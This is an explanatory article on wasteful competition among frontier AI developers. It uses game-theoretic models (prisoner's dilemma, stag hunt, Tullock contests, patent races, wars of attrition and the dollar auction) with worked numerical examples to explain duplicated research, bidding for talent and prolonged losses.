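# Wasteful competition in AI development: duplicated research, bidding for talent and wars of attrition

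## When a race leaves every competitor worse off

Wasteful competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is rivalry in which developers spend so heavily to get ahead of one another that all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. The term applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet built, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The alternative is coordinated restraint, in which all rivals spend less or move more slowly together.

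The idea that a race can leave every competitor worse off comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Every developer may foresee the loss, want to avoid it, and still race. A game with two players and two choices can show how.

### Two developers and one prize

Two developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, such as the profits from being first with a new kind of AI system. Each can spend $5 billion (restraint) or $25 billion (racing). Each decides without knowing the other's choice, and neither gets its money back. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a contest, in which every entrant pays for its effort but the prize goes only or mainly to the winner.

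If both developers hold back and spend $5 billion each, each has an even chance at the prize. That chance is worth $50 billion on average, or $45 billion after costs. If both race and spend $25 billion each, the odds are still even because each still accounts for half the spending, but each keeps only $25 billion on average. If only one races, it accounts for $25 billion of the $30 billion spent, so it wins five times out of six and keeps $58.3 billion on average. Its rival wins one time in six and keeps $11.7 billion on average.

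| One developer's average profit, in $ billion | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 45 | 11.7 |
| It races | 58.3 | 25 |

Read the table down the columns. Against a rival that holds back, racing brings 58.3 and restraint 45. Against a rival that races, racing brings 25 and restraint 11.7. Racing is better by 13.3 in both cases, so a developer doesn't even need to guess what the other will do. In the language of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, racing "strictly dominates" restraint, and two rational players finish with less than two irrational ones could have had. Here they finish with 25 each when 45 each was on offer. A game with these properties is a prisoner's dilemma: racing pays best whatever the rival does, though both would gain if neither raced. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome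 from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. (The figure of 25 is not arbitrary. It is what each developer would end up spending if it could choose any amount, as contest theory shows.)

A mutual promise to hold back would not help the two developers much, because each is $13.3 billion better off breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. A fine of more than $13.3 billion on whoever races would make restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does, and if the fine works, nobody pays it. A prisoner's dilemma needs this kind of enforcement, by a government, a contract or some other means of making racing expensive.

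### Adding a loss that falls on both

Racing might also be dangerous, because hurried work could cause an accident that drives customers away from every AI company, including the careful ones. This is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's progress imposes on all of them. Suppose the expected damage is $20 billion for each developer whenever at least one of them races.

| One developer's average profit, in $ billion | Rival holds back | Rival races |
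|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 45 | −8.3 |
| It races | 38.3 | 5 |

Only one comparison has changed direction. If its rival holds back, a developer that races now gets 38.3, less than the 45 it would get by also holding back. If its rival races, racing is still better, because it yields 5 while holding back loses 8.3. So both holding back and both racing are equilibria, and both developers much prefer the one in which they hold back.

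This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint if and only if the other is also restrained. The name goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. His paper on how much a society ought to save, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), compared the "assurance problem" with the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt. In the Tanner Lectures (2024), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives payoff tables for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma that differ in only one number. Mutual cooperation yields 3 in both games, but defecting against a cooperator yields 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

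Mutual restraint can be hard to reach even when it is an equilibrium. As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, a player without enough confidence in the others does best to defect. In the game above, if the rival holds back, restraint raises a developer's payoff by 6.7 (from 38.3 to 45). If the rival races, restraint lowers it by 13.3 (from 5 to −8.3). Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the developer thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is more than two thirds, so 60 percent is not enough.

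The larger the shared loss, the less confident a developer needs to be that the other will hold back before it does the same. The confidence needed is $13.3 billion divided by the loss, so a loss of $40 billion lowers it to one third. If the loss is below $13.3 billion, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. However large a hazard of this form is, a developer that is sure the other will race has no reason to hold back, because the damage will occur either way.

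The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, a developer needs good evidence about its rival, so an inspector who can only look and report may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector is useless unless a fine backs up the report, because a developer that learns its rival is holding back can get 58.3 by racing. Researchers disagree about which of the two games the real AI race resembles.

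It might also be a *deadlock*, game theorists' name for a game in which racing dominates and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game whose single rounds have this form. Two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each, and two who both choose the safe one get 1 each. The dilemma appears only over the race as a whole, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so racing is worse for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. Players in a model can therefore be tempted to race without ending up worse off, and whether they do end up worse off depends on estimates of the payoffs and the risk.

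### Worse off for whom

An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another feasible outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual racing is Pareto-inefficient among the developers, because mutual restraint would give each of them $20 billion more. A low combined profit does not prove that an outcome is Pareto-inefficient. When one developer races alone, combined profits are $70 billion, short of the $90 billion under mutual restraint, but none of the other three outcomes would make one developer better off without making the other worse off. Sharing the gain from stopping would require a payment between the two developers.

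A race is also not Pareto-inefficient if one of the racers prefers it to mutual restraint. A developer that believes it has a better than 70 percent chance of winning an all-out race expects a payoff of more than 45 (70 minus 25), so it would turn down mutual restraint, which gives it 45 at even odds. If both developers believe this about themselves, at least one of them is wrong, but neither will agree to restraint.

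In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) reviews situations in which each person does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect. He contrasts two famous accounts of self-interest. In Garrett Hardin's, herdsmen ruin a shared pasture because each keeps adding animals, since the owner gets all the profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. In Adam Smith's, the butcher and the baker feed the town by serving their own interests. In Dawes's view, the two men were describing different situations, because the side effects of each herdsman's choice do more harm than he gains, while those of the baker's work are good.

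An AI race can both benefit and harm people outside it. Two bakers in a price war are in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. If the bakers agreed to stop, they would see the agreement as coordinated restraint, while their customers would see it as a cartel. A race that is Pareto-inefficient for developers is therefore not necessarily inefficient for society. A race can also be inefficient for society even if every developer profits, because its accidents might harm the public.

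The developers' loss can include transfers as well as waste. A transfer moves money from one party to another without using anything up, while waste uses up labor, equipment or materials that could have produced something elsewhere. Suppose that, of the extra $40 billion the two developers spend when both race, $15 billion is higher pay for researchers who would have done the same work anyway (the split is invented). That $15 billion is a transfer to the researchers. The other $25 billion pays for people, chips and electricity taken from other uses. If all the additional research merely repeats the rival's, society is $25 billion poorer. If it gives users improvements worth more than $25 billion that they don't have to pay for, society gains even though the race cost the developers $40 billion.

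Transfers still do harm, however, because people spend real resources to get them. In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) argued that the prospect of taking extra money from customers leads firms to spend resources competing for a monopoly. Economists had usually treated that money as a transfer, and so as no cost to society. Posner compared the competition with theft, in which stolen goods only change hands, but thieves put effort into stealing and owners into protecting themselves. He assumed that firms can compete for the monopoly at constant cost and keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected value. Under these assumptions, the competition uses up the monopoly's entire value, compared with half the value in the two-developer race.

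A fair objection to this way of counting is that it compares spending with an alternative that may not be available. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that buying locks, which protect a house more cheaply than a round-the-clock police guard, is not obviously wasteful. Locks are a waste compared with a world without thieves, but nobody can choose that world. Similarly, AI spending is Pareto-inefficient only if a better alternative is feasible, and mutual restraint may not be feasible for a developer that cannot trust or check its rivals.

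### Five conditions for a "structural tragedy"

Dawes defined a social dilemma by two inequalities. Let D(m) be a defector's payoff when m players cooperate, and C(m) a cooperator's payoff when m players, including that one, cooperate. A group of N players faces a dilemma if D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N). The $100 billion game meets both conditions, because D(0) = 25 is greater than C(1) = 11.7, D(1) = 58.3 is greater than C(2) = 45, and D(0) = 25 is less than C(2) = 45. Dawes called the resulting equilibrium "deficient". The inequalities compare each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs, so applying them doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

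In a working paper first circulated in December 2025 and corrected in November 2026, Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, builds on Dawes and applies the result to AI. Ali Dasdan calls a situation a "structural tragedy" when it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent actors each control their own choices, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
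3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do (dominance).
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did (Pareto-inefficiency).
5. Agreements are hard to enforce, because there is no authority over the actors, because they cannot observe or afford to monitor one another, or because their promises are not credible.

The third and fourth are Dawes's inequalities. Together they guarantee that universal racing is the only equilibrium and that every player would prefer universal restraint. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the converse also held for all games. Dasdan has since limited that claim to identical players, because unequal players can end up in the same trap without racing being the dominant choice for each of them. The two-developer game can be adapted to show that one developer with a dominant reason to race is enough. If one developer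 takes the shared loss of $20 billion seriously and the other ignores it, the careless developer races whatever happens. The careful one would hold back if the other did, but it expects the other to race and so races too.

When both developers take the shared loss seriously, racing is no longer a dominant strategy for either, and the game falls outside a strict reading of the five conditions. The bad outcome can still persist, as Dasdan notes it does in bank runs. Depositors have reason to withdraw only when they fear that others will, and deposit insurance stops the run by removing that fear. Dasdan argues that racing is dominant in AI because a developer that races gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, while one that holds back becomes obsolete if they race. But the revised paper describes this as "argued, not derived" and allows that the problem may be one of assurance, in which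 each developer would hold back if it expected the others to.

The paper includes a useful formula on the fifth condition. Suppose that rivals compete for one prize after another, hold back as long as no violation has been detected, and all race forever after the first detected violation. This arrangement holds exactly when (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv for every player. G is the one-time gain from racing against restrained rivals, v is what a player gains per round from mutual restraint compared with mutual racing, ψ is the chance of detecting a violation, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. In the $100 billion prisoner's dilemma, G is 13.3 and v is 20. If detection is certain, a δ of 0.4 is enough, which doesn't require much patience. If only one violation in ten is detected, δ has to be about 0.87. If the developers believe that they are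 racing for a single decisive prize, they expect no next round, so the threat of future racing doesn't deter them.

The argument that AI development meets these conditions is most open to doubt on the fourth. Dasdan's main argument is that an AI system that escapes control would harm the winner along with the losers, and that no developer can be sure of winning. This works only if the danger is large enough to outweigh the prize and developers consider it when they decide. If they discount it, only ordinary commercial loss remains. An earlier version of the paper asserted that the resulting "war of attrition" was Pareto-inefficient. In the corrected version, Dasdan says this is true only if every developer would prefer coordinated investment to the contest, and that rivals paying for the same work twice does not prove that they all would.

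That commercial loss can take four forms. Developers may pay separately for the same research. They may bid up the pay of a limited number of researchers. They may build more data centers than they will want once the boom ends, a surplus known as a capital overhang. Or they may keep losing money for years, each hoping another will give up first, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

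## Contest and patent-race models: why research is duplicated

Developers racing to be first may each pay for the same research, because each gains by finishing ahead of the others even when its work adds little to theirs. Economists study this with contest models, which show how much rivals will spend on a prize of fixed size, and patent-race models, which also account for how research spending can make an invention arrive sooner.

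### Tullock's contest

The $100 billion game simplifies a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock analyzed in 1980, in work on how firms compete for government favors. Tullock's version allows any number of rivals, and each can spend any amount.

Suppose the prize is worth V, one developer spends x and its rivals together spend Y. Its chance of winning is again its share of the total, so its average profit is

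V · x/(x + Y) − x

Differentiating shows that one more dollar of spending adds V · Y/(x + Y)² dollars to its expected winnings. This amount shrinks as x grows. The developer does best to keep spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when

V · Y = (x + Y)²

If there are n equal developers, all of them spend the same x. The rivals of any one developer then spend Y = (n − 1)x, and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(n − 1)x = n²x², and therefore:

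- each developer spends (n − 1)V/n²
- all of them together spend (n − 1)V/n
- each keeps V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n² on average

| Developers competing for $100 billion | Each spends, in $ billion | Together they spend | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

In the first row, neither developer gains by spending slightly more or less. If its rival spends 25, a developer keeps 25 on average by also spending 25, but only 24.98 by spending 24 or 26.

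The waste arises because a developer that improves its own odds of winning worsens its rival's. When both spend $25 billion, another $1 billion raises one developer's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion, and lowers its rival's chance by the same amount. The developer breaks even, but its rival loses $1 billion, and neither has a reason to count the other's loss. If they decided together, they would spend next to nothing, since one of them will win the prize in any case. Economists call the share of the prize that competitors spend trying to win it *rent dissipation*. Here it is 50 percent with two developers and 75 percent with four.

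Total spending can be higher when entry is open. In *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985) studied contests that anyone can enter for a fee. Firms keep joining until they expect no more from the contest than from other investments. Suppose the contest above had an entry fee of $5 billion. Four developers would each keep $1.25 billion after the fee, but with five, each would lose $1 billion, so entry stops at four. Their spending and fees total $95 billion.

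Dissipation also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. Tullock modelled this by raising each rival's spending to a power r before calculating its share of the total. Two equal rivals competing for a prize worth V then spend rV/4 each, as long as r is no more than 2. For a prize worth 100, they spend 12.5 each if luck matters a lot and r is 0.5. If r is 2, they spend 50 each, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

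### When the highest spender always wins

In an *all-pay auction*, every rival pays its bid and the highest bidder is certain to win. Rivals cannot settle on predictable bids. If two developers both planned to spend $40 billion, either could win outright by spending slightly more. They could keep outbidding each other up to $100 billion, where both would do better to drop out. But if one dropped out, the other would need to spend almost nothing to win, and the first would want to come back in.

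Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that rivals in this position must make their spending unpredictable. With two rivals, each picks an amount at random between zero and V, with every amount equally likely. A developer that spends x then wins with probability x/V, so its expected winnings equal the x it paid. Since every amount up to V brings an average profit of zero, neither developer has a reason to change. Each spends $50 billion on average, so their combined spending equals, on average, the whole value of the prize.

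More rivals don't change this total, since each of n rivals spends V/n on average. Two rivals are enough to use up the whole prize in this contest, although economists had often assumed that it takes many, and the AI frontier has only a few developers. The total is an average, and in any single contest two rivals might spend almost nothing or almost $200 billion.

Hillman and Samet add that rivals who dislike risk spend less than the full prize. A minimum stake also reduces spending, but it doesn't help the rivals. If two developers must each spend at least $20 billion to compete for a $100 billion prize, each stays out 20 percent of the time, and their combined spending averages $96 billion. But both stay out 4 percent of the time and nobody gets the prize, so the average prize is also $96 billion.

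AI research probably lies between Tullock's contest and the all-pay auction. A developer that outspends its rivals on research may still produce a worse model, as in Tullock's contest. But if customers can easily switch to the best model, a small lead may bring in most of the revenue, which is closer to the all-pay auction.

### Patent races

Spending in these contests only decides who gets the prize, whereas research spending also benefits customers if it brings an invention sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models both effects. Each of several identical firms makes a single payment at the start, which sets its discovery rate, meaning its chance of success in each short period. The date of success is random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. A firm's chance of being first is its discovery rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, so the model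 contains Tullock's contest with discovery rates in place of spending.

A firm with discovery rate h can expect a reward of

W · h/(h + a + r)

where W is the value of the prize when someone wins it, a is the combined discovery rate of the rivals, and r is the interest rate at which the firm discounts future money. Take two firms with discovery rates of 0.2 a year each, an interest rate of 10 percent and a prize of $100 billion. Each expects $40 billion before costs. If one of them raises its rate to 0.3, its expected reward rises to $50 billion, while the rival's falls to $33.3 billion. The faster firm would pay up to $10 billion for a speed-up that is worth only $3.3 billion to the two of them together. The other $6.7 billion comes out of the rival's prospects.

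For this reason, Loury concluded that each firm does more research than is best for society, whatever the number of firms. He also found that too many firms enter. If a laboratory has to reach a certain size to work efficiently, firms keep entering until all their laboratories are below that size. Adding a rival makes each firm spend less, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but the firms together still produce the invention sooner.

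Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption of Loury's model in a reply also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*. Besides a fixed cost, firms in their model pay for research continuously until one of them wins. Adding a rival now makes each firm research harder, because more rivals make staying in the race less valuable and so increase what a firm gains by winning today. As in Loury's model, each firm still does too much research and too many firms enter.

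A new entrant's effect on its rivals' spending thus depends on whether they can stop paying once the race is over. A data center that a developer has already built resembles Loury's single payment. Salaries and rented computing power are closer to the ongoing costs in Lee and Wilde's model, if the developer can cut them quickly.

*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) compares how fast firms do research, how many separate laboratories they run and how much risk they take. In one version, according to Reinganum's (1989) survey *The Timing Of Innovation Research Development And Diffusion*, spending works like a bid in an auction, and a higher bid brings an earlier invention date. Competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, and may make research too fast and too cautious.

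They also found that a monopolist can gain by making an invention before potential competitors do. Suppose an established firm earns $100 billion as the only seller, but two sellers would earn $35 billion each. A newcomer would pay up to $35 billion for the invention that lets it into the market, while the established firm would pay up to $65 billion to keep the newcomer out. Some spending in a race may therefore go toward protecting an existing position.

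In these early models, firms make one investment decision and cannot react to one another's progress, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, a model of two firms developing a dangerous technology. Later models let rivals watch each other, catch up or give up. But Tullock's contest is still used, and *Racing to Ruin* uses its formula to divide profits between the firms in its main example.

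### Five attempts where two would do

A simpler example shows how many firms a race attracts and what the extra ones add. Suppose an invention is worth $100 billion. Each firm can make one attempt, which costs $15 billion and succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If several firms succeed, one of them, chosen at random, gets the whole $100 billion. Assume for now that this prize equals the invention's full value to society.

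With n attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Society gains 100 times that chance, minus 15 for every attempt. The firms split the expected prize equally, so each earns 100(1 − 0.7ⁿ)/n − 15.

| Attempts | Chance that someone succeeds | What the last attempt adds, in $ billion | Society's gain after costs | Each firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
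| 2 | 51% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 66% | 14.7 | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 76% | 10.3 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 7.2 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 |

Society does best with two attempts, because a third would add $14.7 billion to the expected value of the invention and cost $15 billion. But a third, fourth and fifth firm can each expect a profit, so entry stops only at five, when a sixth firm would expect to lose money. The fifth attempt adds only $7.2 billion in expected value, yet the firm making it expects $16.6 billion before costs. The difference of $9.4 billion comes from the other four firms, whose chances of getting the prize fall.

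The five firms together keep $8.2 billion, although $21 billion was available. All five could gain if three stayed out and the other two paid them to do so. Without payment, the three would get nothing for staying out, so they have no reason to do it.

Duplicate discoveries become common in a race like this. With five attempts, the chance that two or more succeed is 47 percent. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) discusses such cases, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples", and points out that counting them may understate the duplicated effort, because historians rarely record the teams that tried and failed. But some duplicates don't prove that there is too much research. Even with two attempts, the best number here, both succeed 9 percent of the time.

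### When everyone follows the same approach

The example assumes that each firm's chance of success is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all the firms use the same method, so that they all succeed or all fail. The chance of getting the invention then stays at 30 percent however many firms try. A single attempt yields $15 billion on average after costs. A second firm would just break even, but its costs would wipe out the whole $15 billion gain. If five firms entered expecting their methods to be independent, society would lose $45 billion on average, or $9 billion per firm.

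Firms may choose similar methods even when society would gain more from different ones. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 billion prize, which they split equally if both succeed. The second firm has already paid for its research team and must choose what it works on. It can copy the first firm's method, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or try an unrelated one with a 15 percent chance. If it copies, both firms succeed or fail together, and its expected share of the prize is $15 billion. The unrelated method would give it an expected share of only $12.75 billion, so it copies. But the unrelated method would raise the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 30 to 40.5 percent, which is worth $10.5 billion to society.

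Dasgupta and Maskin show that this bias holds more generally in a model of two firms that choose from a range of projects. When a firm moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the firm fails. Society benefits from this insurance, but in a winner-take-all race the firm gets nothing for providing it.

Dasgupta and Maskin also find that firms take too much risk under fairly broad conditions, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that firms may take too little. The direction of the bias depends on how a model represents risk. Dasgupta and Maskin say that their analysis does not settle whether competition leads to too much research overall.

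### Why more attempts may be better

Firms usually capture only part of an invention's value. Customers may pay less for a product than it is worth to them, and other firms may learn from it without paying, a benefit called a *spillover*. In the example with independent attempts, if the winner's prize stays at $100 billion but the invention is worth more than that to society, five firms still enter because their own rewards haven't changed. Five attempts is the right number if the invention is worth $250 billion, but at $300 billion a sixth would be worthwhile for society, so the race produces too little research.

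Together, the firms would still make more money with two attempts than with five. The same race can therefore be wasteful for the developers and still involve too few attempts for society. Whether there are too few depends on how large spillovers are relative to business stealing (the part of a firm's gain that is only a rival's loss). Economists have tried to measure both.

Parallel attempts can also save money directly, as the economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study of US Air Force research for RAND, an American research organization. He favored parallel projects when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when it was unclear which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

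Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells a numerical example from a later version of Nelson's work. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 0.4 probability of being good, and tests on the prototype show whether it is. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the Air Force can finish the better one, so the expected cost falls to $88 million, even after paying for the second prototype, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts."

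Scherer reports that when the United States was building the atomic bomb, the authorities initially backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In late 1941, the centrifuge method was one of the two that looked best, but the authorities canceled its plant less than a year later.

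Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in turn, and stopping at the first good one, would cost $80.4 million on average and take 65.7 months. This is cheaper than building any number of prototypes at once, but slower. Whether the time saved by parallel work is worth the extra money depends on how much is lost by waiting.

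Nelson's example also has a single buyer who sees every test and drops the worse design. Two rival companies that keep their results secret might each complete their own design. On Nelson's figures, the first finished aircraft would still arrive after 50.8 months on average, but the two companies would spend $180 million instead of $88 million. Almost all the extra cost comes from finishing both designs. By the same reasoning, small competing experiments in AI may be worth the money, but it may not be worth the money for several developers to separately take similar ideas through to full-scale training.

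### The assumptions that decide the matter

How much research effort a race wastes depends mainly on whether the prize is fixed, whether the winner takes all of it, whether rivals use similar approaches and whether they keep their results secret.

Spending can still be wasteful when it increases the prize. Suppose that in Tullock's contest with two developers, every dollar they spend adds 50 cents to the prize. Each dollar then effectively costs them 50 cents, so each developer spends $50 billion instead of $25 billion. The prize grows from $100 billion to $150 billion, but each developer still keeps $25 billion after subtracting its spending. The developers as a group lose by spending more unless each additional dollar adds at least a dollar to the prize. Society might gain even if the prize grows by much less than that, provided users receive benefits that are not part of the prize.

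Dividing the prize has a clearer effect. If the two developers are guaranteed $25 billion each and compete only for the remaining $50 billion, each spends $12.5 billion and keeps $37.5 billion on average. A race should therefore use up less of the developers' money when the runner-up can also sell its model at a good profit. Dasgupta and Maskin call the winner-take-all assumption an idealization, since a product that comes second often earns something, but they argue that it usually earns disproportionately little.

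Secrecy keeps firms paying for research that others have already done. It is rarely complete, though, and even the news that a problem can be solved helps rivals. Dasgupta and Maskin quote a history of semiconductors which estimates that, by the end of 1947, about 25 organizations could have made a transistor merely from knowing that one was possible. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the case in which every AI laboratory immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. No laboratory can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private.

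Sharing everything can also leave firms with too little reason to do research. In the example of five firms and independent attempts, suppose the firms had to share any invention equally, whether or not they had helped to find it. A first attempt would cost $15 billion and be worth $30 billion on average, but the firm paying for it would receive only a fifth of that value, or $6 billion. None of the five would try, even though all five would gain from splitting the cost of two attempts.

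## The war of attrition: paying to outlast a rival

A patent race ends with a discovery, but competition between companies that already sell rival products may have no set end. Two companies can lose money year after year in a market with room for only one, each hoping the other will leave first. This war of attrition resembles the all-pay auction, except that both sides stop paying as soon as one quits, so the winner pays only as much as the loser was willing to pay.

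The model comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied animal "displays", contests without fighting in which both animals use up time and energy and the one that continues longer wins. He found that when nothing distinguishes the two opponents, the stable behavior is to persist for an unpredictable length of time. A fixed time is not stable, for the same reason that rivals in an all-pay auction cannot settle on predictable bids.

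### Five years and $200 billion

The same reasoning applies to two developers fighting over a market. The one that ends up with the market to itself gains V, here $200 billion. While both remain, each loses c, here $20 billion a year. A developer that quits pays nothing more and gets nothing.

Take a short period of length dt. Staying for that period costs a developer c · dt. If its rival quits at a rate λ, the chance that the rival quits during the period is λ · dt, so staying brings an expected gain of V · λ · dt. If the gain were larger than the cost, the developer would certainly stay. If it were smaller, the developer would already have left. It can be unpredictable only if it is indifferent between the two, which requires

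V · λ = c, or λ = c/V

So each developer quits at a rate of 20/200, or 10 percent a year. The fight ends when either of them quits, which happens at a combined rate of 20 percent a year, so it lasts five years on average. In five years, at $20 billion a year each, the two developers together spend $200 billion, the whole value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, worth $100 billion, and spends $100 billion on average, so neither can expect to gain anything.

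If the developers had tossed a coin at the start and the loser had left at once, each would have expected $100 billion, so the fight is Pareto-inefficient among them. Maynard Smith remarks that "a population of rational beings" would settle the contest by tossing a coin.

These are averages, and the length of the fight varies widely. It has an 18 percent chance of ending within a year, a 37 percent chance of lasting more than five years and a 14 percent chance of lasting more than ten. In a fight that lasts more than ten years, even the winner loses money, having spent more than $200 billion.

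Lowering the yearly cost of the fight doesn't reduce the total waste, because the fight lasts longer. If each developer lost only $10 billion a year, each would quit at half the rate, the fight would last ten years on average, and the two would still spend $200 billion. Levin (2004) points out in *Wars of Attrition* that the rate of quitting depends only on the ratio of the prize to the running cost, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

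The prize in this calculation is the difference between winning and losing. Maynard Smith noticed that his result seemed absurd, because animals competing for food would burn all the energy the food contained. He answered that the loser can look for food elsewhere, so the prize is only the energy needed to find another meal. Likewise, if the losing developer could sell itself for $50 billion at any time, the two companies would be fighting over $150 billion. Together they would spend $150 billion on average instead of $200 billion, and each could expect to come out $50 billion ahead.

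### Why past spending doesn't end the fight

After five years, each developer has spent $100 billion that it can't recover by leaving. It faces the same choice as on the first day, because another year still costs up to $20 billion and brings about a 10 percent chance of winning $200 billion. The fight can be expected to last another five years, however long it has already gone on. Even a developer that has spent $200 billion, and so can no longer make an overall profit, does no worse by staying than by leaving.

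The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing because one has already spent so much, as when a manager refuses to quit because $100 billion would then have been wasted. A manager who stays because the rival might quit next year is not making that mistake. An outsider who sees only the mounting losses cannot tell which of these reasons a manager has for staying.

The economist Martin Shubik illustrated the same point in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). He described an auction for a dollar in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and the other $1. The first player loses 95 cents by stopping, but would lose only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The other player then faces the same choice at a higher price. Each step looks sensible, yet the bids climb past the value of the prize. Shubik and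 his colleagues played the game at parties and found that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon", according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011).

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, found that rational players pay no more than a dollar in total, on average, in any equilibrium, although Shubik had suspected that they too would pay more. In one equilibrium, two players take turns outbidding each other. If bids rise by 5 cents, the trailing player must raise their own bid by 10 cents to retake the lead, and does so 90 percent of the time. A bidder thus pays 10 cents for a 10 percent chance that the other will stop and let them win the dollar, which is the same trade the developers face each year.

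Individual auctions can still go far beyond a dollar. Once two players are bidding against each other in this way, their combined payments pass $1 in 39 percent of auctions but reach $3 in only about 5 percent. This equilibrium alone is therefore a poor explanation if payments of three to five dollars really are common. Ødegaard and Zheng offer another explanation. The game has a continuum of equilibria, including one in which someone bids 5 cents and everybody else stays out to avoid an expensive bidding war. Players who expect different equilibria may escalate because they have failed to coordinate. Psychology may matter too, and the behavior of party guests is limited evidence of how companies behave.

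### When one side leaves at once

The five-year fight is only one equilibrium of the developers' game. In another, the first developer never quits and the second leaves immediately. Neither has a reason to change, because the second would lose every dollar it spent on staying, while the first pays nothing to outlast a rival that leaves at once. The same holds with the roles reversed. Levin notes that these outcomes waste no resources on fighting. The developer that leaves also does as well as it could expect to in the long fight, where its expected gain was zero.

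For this reason, a coin toss would need less enforcement than a promise to hold back in a prisoner's dilemma. The loser of the toss wants to leave if it believes the winner will stay, whereas a developer that has promised not to race still gains by racing. The two developers need a shared belief about who will give way.

Even an irrelevant difference can create that belief. Maynard Smith showed that "first to arrive stays, second to arrive leaves" can be a stable rule, even if arriving first is no help in a fight. He cites an experiment in which the zoologist Hans Kummer let a male hamadryas baboon form a bond with a female while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, it avoided conflict and left the first with the female. When he reversed the males' roles with another female, the first arrival again kept her. Companies have no such accepted rule, and each can find some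 way in which it came first.

Announcing a limit doesn't help much either. If the developer that announced the lower limit always gave way, as Maynard Smith observes, each developer's only rational announcement would be that it will go on forever.

In the mixed equilibrium, the developer with more to gain is also more likely to lose. Suppose winning is worth $200 billion to developer A but only $100 billion to developer B, and both still lose $20 billion a year. A is indifferent between staying and quitting only if B quits at a rate of 20/200, or 10 percent a year, and B is indifferent only if A quits at 20/100, or 20 percent a year. A therefore quits at twice B's rate and loses two times out of three. Levin calls this strange and suggests that it might be more realistic for the weaker side to drop out immediately.

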